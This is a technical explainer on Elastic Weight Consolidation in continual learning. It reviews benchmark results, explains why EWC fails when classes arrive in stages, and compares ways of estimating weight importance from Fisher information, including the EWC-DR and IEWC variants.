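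Loke and colleagues couldn't match the accuracy in the original paper. They suggest that differences in tuning, network design or computing budget may explain the gap, and wonder whether the original relied on unreported training tricks. But Kutalev and Lapina obtained 95.05% over ten permutations, so it is hard to doubt that a tuned EWC can hold ten permuted tasks in one network. It is less certain how much better this is than careful training without a penalty, which depends on how much the unprotected network forgets.

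### Ten Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes in the screen of a video game and estimates the future reward of each possible action. They drew ten sets of ten games from 19 Atari games that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level, and trained on each set with four random seeds. They presented the games in random order and returned to each one several times.

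A score of 0 on a game meant playing no better than random, and 1 meant human level. Each game counted for at most 1, so that a very high score on one game couldn't make up for failures on others, and the maximum total was 10. With plain training, the total stayed below 1 because the agent could never play more than one game well at any point in training. With EWC, the agent learned several games and its total was much higher, but still lower than that of ten separate DQNs, one for each game.

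EWC had considerable help in this experiment:

- A task-recognition model worked out from the screen which game was being played, and started a new category when no known game fitted.
- Every layer had a few weights of its own for each game, which shifted and rescaled the outputs of its units.
- The agent kept a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game it recognised and trained on samples from it.
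- The network had about four times as many weights as the standard DQN.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the first of these aids by giving the agent the true name of the game, which improved the score only modestly. They didn't separate the effects of the others. The replay buffers matter most for interpreting the result, because EWC's main attraction is that it needs no old data. In this experiment, the agent stored recent experience for every game and computed the importances from it. The experiment shows that EWC can be a useful part of such an agent, but not how well the penalty would work alone.

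The penalty for a game applied only after 20 million frames of play, and the scores with and without EWC began to diverge when the agent returned to protected games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that EWC still fell short of ten separate networks because some weights had been judged unimportant, based on the Fisher information, when they weren't. A test that added noise to the weights of an agent trained on Breakout supported this.

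### Why EWC fails when the classes arrive in stages

Permuted MNIST uses the same ten labels in every task, so it doesn't expose EWC's weakness in class-incremental learning. Van de Ven and colleagues compared all three settings on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides 100 classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of training. The replay method stored 100 examples per class.

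| Data set | Setting | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | Replay | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Task-incremental | 84.32% | 99.06% | 98.98% | 99.67% |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | 60.13% | 63.03% | 93.75% | 98.59% |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 19.89% | 20.64% | 88.79% | 98.17% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Task-incremental | 61.43% | 76.34% | 76.43% | 78.78% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | Domain-incremental | 18.42% | 21.65% | 39.00% | 46.85% |
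| Split CIFAR-100 | Class-incremental | 7.71% | 8.24% | 37.57% | 49.78% |

In task-incremental learning, where the task is known, one can simply train a small separate network for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues did this without using more weights in total and got 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100, slightly better than EWC's good results on both.

Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, attribute the class-incremental failure to comparisons missing from training, such as 1 against 2. They illustrate this with a tiny classifier that has two weights for each class. To score a class, they multiply each of its weights by the matching input value and add the results. The classifier picks the class with the highest score.

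The first task has the input (−1, 1) for class 0 and (1, 1) for class 1. The weights (−1, 0) and (1, 0) separate them, and we now freeze these weights completely, which is the strongest protection possible. The second task has the input (0, −2) for class 2 and (−3, −2) for class 3, and training finds the weights (1, 2) and (−1, 3), which separate those two. These are all the scores:

| Input | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
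|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), class 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1), class 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2), class 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2), class 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Within each pair, the correct class always scores higher, so the classifier gets every input right when it is given the task. When it has to choose among all four classes, it gets every input wrong. Forgetting doesn't cause these errors, because the old weights are unchanged.

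Lesort and colleagues found the same pattern with real networks. They trained on images of handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters, with ten classes in each set. EWC clearly beat fine-tuning when the network knew which set an image came from, but did about as badly as fine-tuning when the network had to choose among all 30 classes. They had tuned $\lambda$ only for the easier setting, so the comparison in the harder one is somewhat unfair to EWC.

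Their argument assumes that the output for a new class doesn't exist until the class arrives. If the network has all its outputs from the start, training on the first task also teaches it not to label a 0 as a 9, and an exact record of the old loss would preserve this. Van de Ven and colleagues provided all the outputs from the start, and EWC still reached only 20.64%, so the quadratic approximation evidently doesn't keep enough of this comparison between old and new classes.

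Training on new classes also pushes down the scores of the old ones, because the usual classification loss makes the outputs compete and there are no old images to push those scores back up. In *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*, Smith, Tian and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce this bias by treating each class as a separate yes-or-no question. On ten-task CIFAR-100, this raised EWC's accuracy only from 7.3% to 7.7%, below the 8.6% of unprotected training with the same loss.

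Prediction distillation, which trains the network to keep giving its previous outputs for the old classes using only the new images, worked much better. Distillation alone reached 25.2% accuracy across all 100 classes, and distillation with EWC reached 22.7%, compared with 56.2% for joint training. Yet adding EWC cut the average loss of accuracy within each old task from 27.2 to 7.8 percentage points. EWC preserved the network's ability to tell apart the classes of one task, as it was designed to, but this didn't improve the choice among all 100.

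Later work improved class-incremental results in two ways. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, calculated importance differently and obtained far higher scores than standard EWC. Pretraining also helped, because a network that has already learned from a large and varied image collection tends to represent different kinds of object differently, even if no later task compares them. It therefore starts with much of the missing ability to tell classes apart.

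Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, adapted a pretrained image model to CIFAR-100 in the class-incremental setting. They trained only a compact update to each layer's weights and used the Fisher information to penalise changes to the full weights. Final accuracy was 87.91% with the Fisher matrix and 82.99% without it. Pretraining therefore accounts for most of the improvement over the single-digit scores above, and EWC adds about five points. Smith and colleagues found that a uniform penalty could outperform EWC with pretrained models, so the advantage that Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw on permuted MNIST from penalising some weights more than others doesn't hold in every setting.

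## Estimating a weight's importance from gradients

EWC's penalty limits weight drift even when its importance estimates are poor, but how well it protects the old task depends on how accurate those estimates are. Van de Ven notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not explain in detail how they computed the importances and released no official code. Later papers rarely explain their calculations either, and programmers use several methods that give different values for the same network.

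### The algorithm and its cost

After training on a task, a program estimates the importances as follows:

1. Freeze the weights. Their current values become the anchors.
2. Pass an old example through the network to get a probability for every label.
3. Pick a label and compute the derivative of its log-probability with respect to each weight. One backward pass, the same computation that ordinary training uses, gives the derivatives for all weights at once.
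4. Square each derivative.
5. Repeat this for the other old examples and average the squares, separately for each weight.

The importance of weight $i$, $F_i$, is the average of its squared derivatives over the examples. The derivatives are squared because raising a weight may make one example's label more probable and another's less. Without squaring, the two derivatives would cancel out, even though both predictions depend on the weight.

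As Wiest notes, estimating a weight's importance from gradients requires computing one gradient per old example and storing one value per weight, so the memory needed does not grow with the amount of data.

The computation should take about as long as one pass through the old data, but it usually takes longer because PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, normally adds up the gradients of a whole batch and returns only the total. To square each example's gradient separately, a program has to process the examples one at a time.

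### Five estimators

The Fisher information is an average over old inputs and, for each input, over labels drawn from the network's predictions. Van de Ven compares five estimators that handle these averages differently. In the formulas below, $g_i(x, y)$ is the derivative of $\log p_w(y \mid x)$ with respect to weight $i$, taken at the anchor.

**Exact.** This estimator uses every old input and every possible label, and weights each label by its predicted probability:

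$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} \sum_{y} p_w(y \mid x)\; g_i(x, y)^2$$

It needs a separate gradient for every class, so a task with 100 classes takes 100 gradients per input. A formula from Kunstner and colleagues shows what the inner sum measures. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. If $s_c$ is the rate at which weight $i$ changes the score of class $c$, the inner sum equals

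$$\sum_c p_c\, s_c^2 - \Big(\sum_c p_c\, s_c\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of $s_c$ under the predicted probabilities. A weight that raises all the scores equally has zero importance because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

The **exact on 500 examples** variant uses the same formula but takes the outer average over only 500 randomly chosen old inputs. Van de Ven knows of only one earlier study that reduced EWC's computation this way.

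**One sampled label.** For each input, the program draws a single label $\tilde y_x$ from the network's predicted probabilities:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{x} g_i(x, \tilde y_x)^2$$

This is correct on average but noisy. Like the exact version, it doesn't need the labels of the old data.

**Observed label.** The program uses the label $y_n$ in the data set, which gives the empirical Fisher:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_{n} g_i(x_n, y_n)^2$$

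**Squared batch gradients.** The program divides the old data into $M$ batches and squares the total gradient of each batch $B$:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{B} \Big( \sum_{n \in B} g_i(x_n, y_n) \Big)^2$$

This version avoids processing the examples one at a time. Van de Ven found it in the popular continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL, and he thinks it is probably the most common version in published research.

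### How much the choice matters

Van de Ven tested the five estimators on Split MNIST and on Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small colour photographs into five pairs. Both tests were task-incremental, with separate output units for each pair. He used a network with two hidden layers of 400 units for Split MNIST and a small convolutional network without pretraining for Split CIFAR-10. He trained on each task for 2,000 steps and ran every version 30 times.

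The table shows the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end of training, using the best $\lambda$ for each estimator, with standard errors for the harder test. The extra time is relative to training without EWC, which took 53 seconds on Split MNIST and 627 seconds on Split CIFAR-10.

| Estimator | Split MNIST | Extra time | Split CIFAR-10 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 68 s | 84.91% ± 0.65 | 345 s |
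| Exact on 500 examples | 98.93% | 5 s | 84.57% ± 0.72 | 41 s |
| One sampled label | 99.12% | 48 s | 83.77% ± 0.72 | 190 s |
| Observed label | 99.12% | 47 s | 83.28% ± 0.77 | 190 s |
| Squared batch gradients (128 examples) | 99.11% | 5 s | 83.38% ± 0.66 | 40 s |
| No EWC | 85.41% | – | 69.53% ± 1.34 | – |

On Split MNIST, the estimators perform about equally well. On Split CIFAR-10, van de Ven considers exact computation substantially better, even when it uses only 500 examples. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the gap between the exact and observed-label versions is 1.63 percentage points, only about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. All five estimators beat no penalty by about 14 to 15 points.

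Programmers square batch gradients to save time. On Split MNIST, ordinary training processed 1.28 million examples, counting repeats, in 53 seconds. Computing importances from observed labels took almost as long, although the data set has only 60,000 training images. The exact version on 500 examples is as fast as the batch version, partly because each task has few classes. It computes one gradient per class for each example, so it needs 1,000 gradients for a task with two classes but would need 10,000 with 20 classes, as many as the observed-label version computes for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes.

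The estimators differed far more in their best $\lambda$. On Split MNIST, it was orders of magnitude larger for squared batch gradients than for the exact version, so using squared batch gradients with a $\lambda$ copied from a paper that computed importances exactly would leave almost no penalty. Van de Ven suspects that changing the estimator could improve many published EWC results. He recommends that papers state how they compute the Fisher information, and that researchers short of computing power estimate it from fewer examples rather than with a cruder formula.

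Wiest more recently compared sampled and observed labels on pretrained models. He rescaled the importances to the same mean to remove differences in overall size, and chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data. The first test split ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions of objects, into ten tasks of 20 classes. Final accuracy was 64.8% with sampled labels and 64.2% with observed ones, a difference of 0.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 1.4).

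The second used three tasks from TRACE, a benchmark for language models, and the scores were 57.6% and 57.0%. The interval for this difference also includes zero. The TRACE scores are weak evidence for comparing the estimators, since unprotected training also scored 57.0%. On ImageNet-R, unprotected training reached only 28.1%, and EWC helped a lot with either kind of label.

### A worked example with one score

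A classifier with a single score shows how far the Fisher and the empirical Fisher can diverge. Suppose the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, and the weight is the score itself. The derivative of the log-probability is then 0.01 if the label is "yes" and −0.99 if it is "no", and the squares are 0.0001 and 0.9801. The Fisher weights them by the predicted probabilities:

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9801 = 0.0099$$

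If 1% of such examples are labelled "no", the empirical Fisher is also 0.0099. If every example is labelled "yes", it is 0.0001, which is 99 times smaller.

A correctly tuned $\lambda$ could compensate if this factor were the same everywhere, but it grows with the network's confidence:

| Probability of the correct label | Fisher | Empirical Fisher, all labels correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
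| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 999 |

Suppose one weight matters only for examples where the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and another only for examples where that probability is 0.99. If the network's scores are equally sensitive to both weights, the true Fisher makes the first about nine times as important as the second, while the empirical Fisher makes it 100 times as important. No single $\lambda$ can correct this difference. The true Fisher also shrinks as confidence grows, but more slowly. Later variants of EWC try to repair this loss of importance.

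When the averages agree, the few examples with a "no" label make up 1% of the data but contribute 99% of the empirical Fisher. Wiest flipped 5% of the training labels for a small trained network and found that the flipped examples supplied 78% of the total importance. With noisy labels, the empirical Fisher can therefore mostly measure how the weights affect predictions on the mislabelled examples.

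Sampling the label also makes the estimate noisy. In this example, each draw gives 0.0001 or, one time in a hundred, 0.9801. With 100 such examples, there is a 37% chance that "no" is never drawn, which makes the estimate 99 times too small. The exact version includes both labels every time, which may be why it did slightly better on Split CIFAR-10.

### The dispute over the empirical Fisher

In *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) defend the use of the empirical Fisher in EWC. They argue that the true Fisher takes too much computation because it needs several backward passes per example. They also argue that the choice makes little difference once the network is well trained, because it then gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, so sampling labels from its predictions is almost the same as using the observed ones.

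Kunstner and colleagues largely rebut the argument that using observed labels saves computation. One sampled label per example gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher and takes the same computation as the observed label. In van de Ven's tests, the two versions took the same time to within a second. Drawing many labels per example would be wasteful because it repeats the computationally heavy part of the gradient calculation, and for high accuracy Kunstner and colleagues recommend the closed formula instead.

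The similarity argument fails in the one-score example. Predicted probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are close to the observed 1 and 0, but 99% of the Fisher's value comes from the label with probability 0.01, so rounding that probability to zero removes nearly all of the value.

According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher matches the Fisher at a minimum of the loss only if the model can represent the true probabilities of the labels and there is enough data to find them. They consider this unlikely for large networks, which can fit almost every training label. High accuracy is not evidence that these conditions hold. In their simulations with a simple classifier, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation when the model's assumptions were correct and accuracy was 73%, but a poor one in two cases where the assumptions were wrong, although accuracy was at least 85%.

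Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients for the observed labels approach zero at an optimum, which leaves almost no penalty. They therefore keep a running average of squared batch gradients during training, which includes some earlier steps when the gradients were larger and avoids an extra pass through the data. They regard this as only a partial solution.

Their results still support the empirical Fisher as a practical choice. In the task-incremental setting, their version of EWC raised accuracy from 90.3% to 99.3% on Split MNIST and from 44.4% to 72.8% on Split CIFAR-100. It needed a $\lambda$ of 75,000 on Split MNIST and 3 million on Split CIFAR-100, as would be expected if the importances were very small.

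Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, mention Kunstner and colleagues' warning but still call the empirical Fisher practical for continual learning. The warning may matter less for EWC than for the training methods Kunstner and colleagues studied. Those methods multiply each step by the inverse of the matrix, so an estimate near zero produces enormous steps. In EWC, such an estimate only weakens the penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ can partly make up for it.

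The true and empirical Fisher matrices also measure different things. Garg and colleagues explain that, for a small drift $\delta$, the quantity $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$ approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. The true Fisher therefore penalises any change in the predicted probabilities on old inputs, while the empirical Fisher, in Wiest's derivation, penalises changes in the loss on old examples. This is a reason to prefer the true Fisher for preserving the network's old behaviour as a whole, even though its measured advantage is small.

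### Squaring after averaging

Squaring the gradient of a whole batch introduces a further error, because gradients of opposite sign from different examples cancel before they are squared. Suppose a weight's derivative is +1 for one example and −1 for another. Averaging the squared derivatives gives 1, but squaring their average gives 0. If the batch contained the whole data set and training had reached a minimum of the old loss, the gradient would be zero, and so would every weight's estimated importance.

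With smaller random batches, the cancellation is only partial. Let the derivatives for one weight have mean $m$ and variance $v$ over the old examples. The empirical Fisher is then $m^2 + v$. For batches of $b$ independently drawn examples, the expected square of the average gradient is

$$m^2 + \frac{v}{b}$$

At a minimum of the loss, $m$ is zero, so the estimate is $b$ times too small. Because this factor is the same for every weight, a larger $\lambda$ fully corrects it, which explains how squared batch gradients could match the observed-label version on Split CIFAR-10. The estimate is still noisier, because 10,000 old examples in batches of 128 give only 79 squares to average.

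If training stops before a minimum, the error differs between weights. For example, suppose two weights have the same $v$, but one has $m = 0$ and the other has $m^2 = 0.01v$. Their empirical Fisher values are $v$ and $1.01v$. With batches of 128, the estimates are about $0.008v$ and $0.018v$, which makes the second weight seem more than twice as important.

The size of the estimate also depends on whether the program averages or sums the loss over a batch. Summing multiplies the gradient by $b$ and its square by $b^2$, so at a minimum of the loss the importances are $b$ times too large instead of $b$ times too small. With 128 examples per batch, the two estimates differ by a factor of 16,384. Van de Ven's formula sums the gradients, so it should need a smaller $\lambda$ than the exact version. He found that a much larger one worked best, which suggests that his program averages the loss,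 as PyTorch does by default.

The LibContinual library's code on Hugging Face multiplies each squared batch gradient by the number of examples in the batch. BeGin, a library for continual learning on graphs, does the same and then divides by the total number of examples. This gives a smaller final batch less weight, but it doesn't undo the cancellation between gradients within each batch, so with an averaged loss the importances remain about $b$ times too small.

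CapyMOA, a library for learning from data streams, lets users set the batch size for estimating importance. By default, the batch size is 32 and the examples come from a buffer of 256, so a full buffer makes eight batches. If a program squares the gradient of an averaged loss, doubling the batch size roughly halves the importances, and $\lambda$ has to double to keep the penalty the same.

*Fishers for Free* (2025) proposes measuring a weight's importance by the running average of its squared gradients, which the Adam optimiser already keeps. This avoids a separate computation, but Adam also squares gradients for whole batches, so the same cancellation between examples occurs.

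### Importance when the output is a number

Forecasting models predict numbers, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, and usually train on the squared error. To define a Fisher information for them, one treats the prediction $f(x)$ as the mean of a Gaussian with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The log-probability of a target $y$ is then

$$\log p_w(y \mid x) = -\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

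and its derivative with respect to weight $i$ is

$$\frac{y - f(x)}{\sigma^2}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

For the Fisher, $y$ comes from the model's own Gaussian, so the average of $(y - f(x))^2$ is $\sigma^2$. Squaring the derivative and averaging gives

$$F_i = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The observed targets no longer appear in the formula. As in the toy network, the importance depends only on how sensitive the prediction is to the weight, and for a fixed $\sigma^2$ it doesn't vanish as the fit improves.

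Many programs instead square the gradient of the training loss. Let $r_n = f(x_n) - y_n$ be the residual, the amount by which prediction $n$ is wrong. If the loss is half the squared error, the average squared gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N_A} \sum_n r_n^2 \left(\frac{\partial f(x_n)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

Each example's sensitivity is now multiplied by its squared residual. Suppose a demand forecast is off by 0.1 on an ordinary day and by 3 on a public holiday, and both predictions are equally sensitive to the weight. The holiday then counts 900 times as much as the ordinary day, whereas the two count equally in the Fisher. The penalty therefore mainly protects the weights that most affect the worst old forecasts. Kunstner and colleagues point out that this importance estimate approaches zero as the residuals shrink.

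If the size of the residuals is unrelated to the sensitivities, the two estimates differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting $\lambda$ can offset. But the two are probably related if the model relies on particular weights for unusual days and also predicts those days badly.

Computing the Fisher directly takes one backward pass per output for each example, because the squared sensitivities of all outputs add up when their noise is independent. A traffic model that predicts 12 future readings for each of 100 sensors therefore needs 1,200 passes per example. Drawing one random set of targets from the model's Gaussian reduces this to a single pass and is still correct on average. Some programs for classifiers use the most likely label instead of a random one. That shortcut fails here because the most likely target is the prediction itself, so the gradient is always zero, as Kunstner and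 colleagues note.

The squared loss gradient also depends on the units. Wiest confirmed that multiplying a loss by 10 multiplies these importances by 100. If a traffic model reports speeds in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour, its squared errors become about 13 times smaller and its squared gradients 168 times smaller. $\lambda$ then has to be 13 times larger to keep the same balance between the old and new tasks.

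## When well-learned examples get too little weight

When importance is computed from observed labels, an old example whose label the network predicts with near certainty produces almost no gradient. It adds almost nothing to any weight's importance, even though later training can still destroy the prediction. Two papers from 2026 try to fix this. Liu and Chang change the loss used to compute importance, and Wiest rescales each example's gradient.

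### Why confident predictions add so little

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the correct class is $c$, the loss is

$$-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$. The term $-z_c$ adds −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, the derivative of the loss is

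$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs $h_j$, so the derivative for a last-layer weight is $(p_k - y_k)\,h_j$, and the weight's importance is the average of $(p_k - y_k)^2 h_j^2$. As the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, $p_k$ approaches $y_k$ for every class and these values shrink. The gradients of earlier layers shrink too, because they are computed from the same differences. Wiest shows that if the correct class has probability $1-\varepsilon$, the squared differences add up to between $\varepsilon^2$ and $2\varepsilon^2$. An example's contribution to the importance values therefore falls roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

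Giving a well-learned example little weight is reasonable when drift is small, because the loss on that example barely changes. When drift is larger, the penalty can be far too small. Suppose a two-class network has a score of 6.9 for the correct answer, which is a probability of 0.999, and later training lowers the score by 10. The loss rises from 0.001 to 3.14, and the answer is now wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for this change is only 0.00005 under the empirical Fisher. Under the true Fisher, which uses labels drawn from the network's predictions, it is 0.05, a thousand times larger but still about 60 times smaller than the rise in loss.

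As the one-score example showed, no single $\lambda$ corrects this when confidence varies between examples. Raising $\lambda$ too far can also make the most important weight overshoot its anchor. *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* (2018) points out that a $\lambda$ low enough to prevent this may hold moderately important weights too loosely.

The same thing happens outside classification. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that importances computed after training had converged gave a penalty of about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss. Its remedy was to compute them at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still sizeable. This restores the penalty's effect, but the importances are measured at the weights from the tenth pass, while the penalty pulls the network towards the weights from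 the end of training.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang call their method EWC-DR, for "EWC Done Right". Training is unchanged. When the program computes importance, it flips the sign of every logit before the softmax:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}}$$

It then squares the gradient of the resulting loss as usual. A network that was nearly certain of the correct class now gives that class a probability near zero, so the gradient is large. For a last-layer weight, $(y_k - \tilde p_k)^2$ replaces $(p_k - y_k)^2$.

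Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), a related method from 2018, avoids vanishing gradients differently. It measures how much each weight affects the length of the logit vector, which requires no labels. For last-layer weights, the importance is proportional to $|z_k| / \lVert z \rVert$. Liu and Chang object that MAS then protects the weights behind a strongly negative logit as much as those behind a strongly positive one. They call this redundant protection because the class with the negative logit already has a probability of almost zero, so holding its weights in place does little for old predictions and hinders new learning.

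According to Liu and Chang, EWC-DR avoids the fault because the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes stay small. Their sum can't be small, though, because all the reversed probabilities add up to 1 and the correct class has almost none of that total. The effect depends on how the wrong classes share the rest. The table shows this for four classes, of which the first is correct. Each number is the factor that the method assigns to a class's last-layer weights, before multiplying by the hidden units' outputs.

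| Logits | Class | EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | Correct | 0.0004 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | Each wrong class | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.11 |
| (5, 0, 0, −5) | Correct | 0.0002 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| (5, 0, 0, −5) | Second and third | 0.00004 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| (5, 0, 0, −5) | Last | 0.000000002 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The claim roughly holds for the logits (5, 0, 0, 0), where reversal multiplies all of EWC's factors by about 2,500 without changing their proportions. For (5, 0, 0, −5), reversal gives the last class nearly as much importance as the correct one, although the network assigns it the lowest probability. Liu and Chang criticise MAS for this same redundant protection, which plain EWC doesn't have.

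Liu and Chang's measurements on real images fall between these cases. For CIFAR-100 images of one class, they summed the importance of the last-layer weights belonging to each of five classes. With EWC-DR, the correct class got 41.38 and the wrong ones between 2.51 and 11.12. The correct class's share of the total was 62%, compared with 56% for EWC and 33% for MAS. Reversal therefore concentrated importance on the correct class only a little more than EWC did, but it raised that class's importance 189-fold, from 0.219 with EWC.

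By reversing the logits, EWC-DR also gives little weight to examples that the network gets badly wrong. If the correct class has a logit of −5 and the other three have 0, the reversed loss is close to zero, and the example adds almost nothing to the importance estimates. This is useful if such examples are mislabelled, but harmful if they are hard, correctly labelled cases that the network has half learned.

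### The class-incremental tests

Liu and Chang tested EWC-DR on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet-Subset (100 classes of larger photographs) and on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small ones). They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, from scratch, stored no old images, and averaged three runs. In the "big start" design, the network first learned half of the classes and then the rest in steps. In the other design, all tasks had the same number of classes. These are the final accuracies over all classes with ten steps after the big start, or with ten equal tasks:

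| Data set | Design | EWC | Online EWC | MAS | EWC-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Big start | 11.53% | 26.36% | 29.09% | 44.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | Equal tasks | 10.62% | 17.45% | 23.41% | 29.41% |
| ImageNet-Subset | Big start | 5.76% | 16.12% | 13.72% | 58.94% |
| ImageNet-Subset | Equal tasks | 10.60% | 12.78% | 24.36% | 35.02% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Big start | 7.00% | 20.03% | 15.32% | 31.43% |
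| Tiny-ImageNet | Equal tasks | 11.42% | 16.77% | 11.56% | 21.46% |

Online EWC keeps one running total of importance. EWC-DR ranked first in every setting Liu and Chang tried, including five and twenty steps. The largest gain in final accuracy was 54.74 percentage points, on ImageNet-Subset in the big-start setting, with 50 initial classes and five steps.

Plain EWC's 5.76% with ten steps on ImageNet-Subset is about what a network would score if it remembered only the last five classes, so the penalty had almost no effect. Starting with 50 classes also favors methods that change the network little, since a network that kept those classes perfectly and learned nothing afterwards would score 50%. EWC-DR's 58.94% is above that, so it must have learned some later classes, but its 44.88% on CIFAR-100 could have come from the first 50 alone. Equal tasks are a better test, because a network frozen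 after the first ten of 100 classes could score at most 10%. EWC-DR still won there, by smaller margins, and with twenty equal tasks its final accuracy was only 17% to 18% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-Subset.

Liu and Chang averaged the accuracy after each stage of training in a single run on CIFAR-100 with a big start and ten steps. EWC-DR reached 62.1%, compared with 26.4% for EWC and between 61.8% and 65.2% for three recent methods that also store no old images. Liu and Chang don't present EWC-DR as the best method available.

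### Was plain EWC given a fair chance?

The experiments use the PyCIL library, whose EWC code, as van de Ven found, squares the gradient of a whole batch rather than each example's gradient separately. The published pseudocode for EWC-DR does this too, so batching probably affected both methods, though not equally. Near a minimum of the ordinary loss, the gradients of different examples mostly cancel. The trained network is not at a minimum of the reversed loss, so the gradients of that loss need not cancel. Batching would then shrink EWC's importances much more than EWC-DR's, in addition to the shrinkage from confident predictions.

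A sufficiently large $\lambda$ could offset much of this, as it did in van de Ven's tests, so the comparison depends on how Liu and Chang tuned $\lambda$ for the EWC baseline. For EWC-DR, they varied it from 1,000 to 50,000 on ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks and found a broad peak at 10,000 to 20,000, but they report neither a value nor a similar search for EWC. In their last-layer measurements, EWC's importances were about 170 times smaller in total, so matching the pull of EWC-DR at $\lambda = 10{,}000$ would take a $\lambda$ of about 1.7 million. That value is plausible, since Chaudhry and colleagues used 3 million on Split CIFAR-100.

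Online EWC's scores also suggest that the baseline was too weak. It uses the same vanishing gradients as EWC and differs in how it combines the tasks, yet on CIFAR-100 with a big start it scored more than twice as high as EWC, a gap that vanishing gradients cannot explain. In *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026), plain EWC with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached a final accuracy of up to 30.9%, whereas EWC's best result in any of Liu and Chang's settings was 20.78%. The class splits may differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

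The reversal may well help, but a gain of more than 50 points probably reflects a comparison between a working penalty and one that had almost no effect. $\lambda$ would have to be tuned separately for each method to show how much of the gain comes from better relative importances.

### Penalising movement instead of loss

Wiest starts from his derivation of EWC with observed labels, in which the penalty is the squared first-order change in each old example's loss. Let $r_n$ be the gradient of example $n$'s loss with respect to the network's outputs, which for a classifier is the vector of differences $p_k - y_k$. If drift moves the outputs by a small amount $\Delta z$, the loss changes by about $r_n^\top \Delta z$. When $r_n$ is tiny, even a sizeable movement adds almost nothing to the penalty.

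His method, Improved EWC (IEWC), penalises the movement instead. All outputs with the same loss form a level set, like a contour line on a map. On nearly flat ground, a hiker can cross a long stretch between contours and hardly change altitude. EWC charges for the change in altitude, and IEWC charges for the distance walked at right angles to the contour. To first order, the squared distance is

$$\frac{(r_n^\top \Delta z)^2}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2}$$

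Expressed in terms of the weights, this gives the importance

$$F_i = \frac{1}{N_A} \sum_n \frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2 + \tau}$$

where $g_{n,i}$ is the derivative of example $n$'s loss with respect to weight $i$. The small number $\tau$ is a damping term that keeps the division stable. Without it, multiplying an example's loss by any positive constant leaves its contribution unchanged. A 2024 paper on faster training had already proposed the same normalised matrix, under the name improved empirical Fisher, and Wiest's derivation gives a reason to use it against forgetting.

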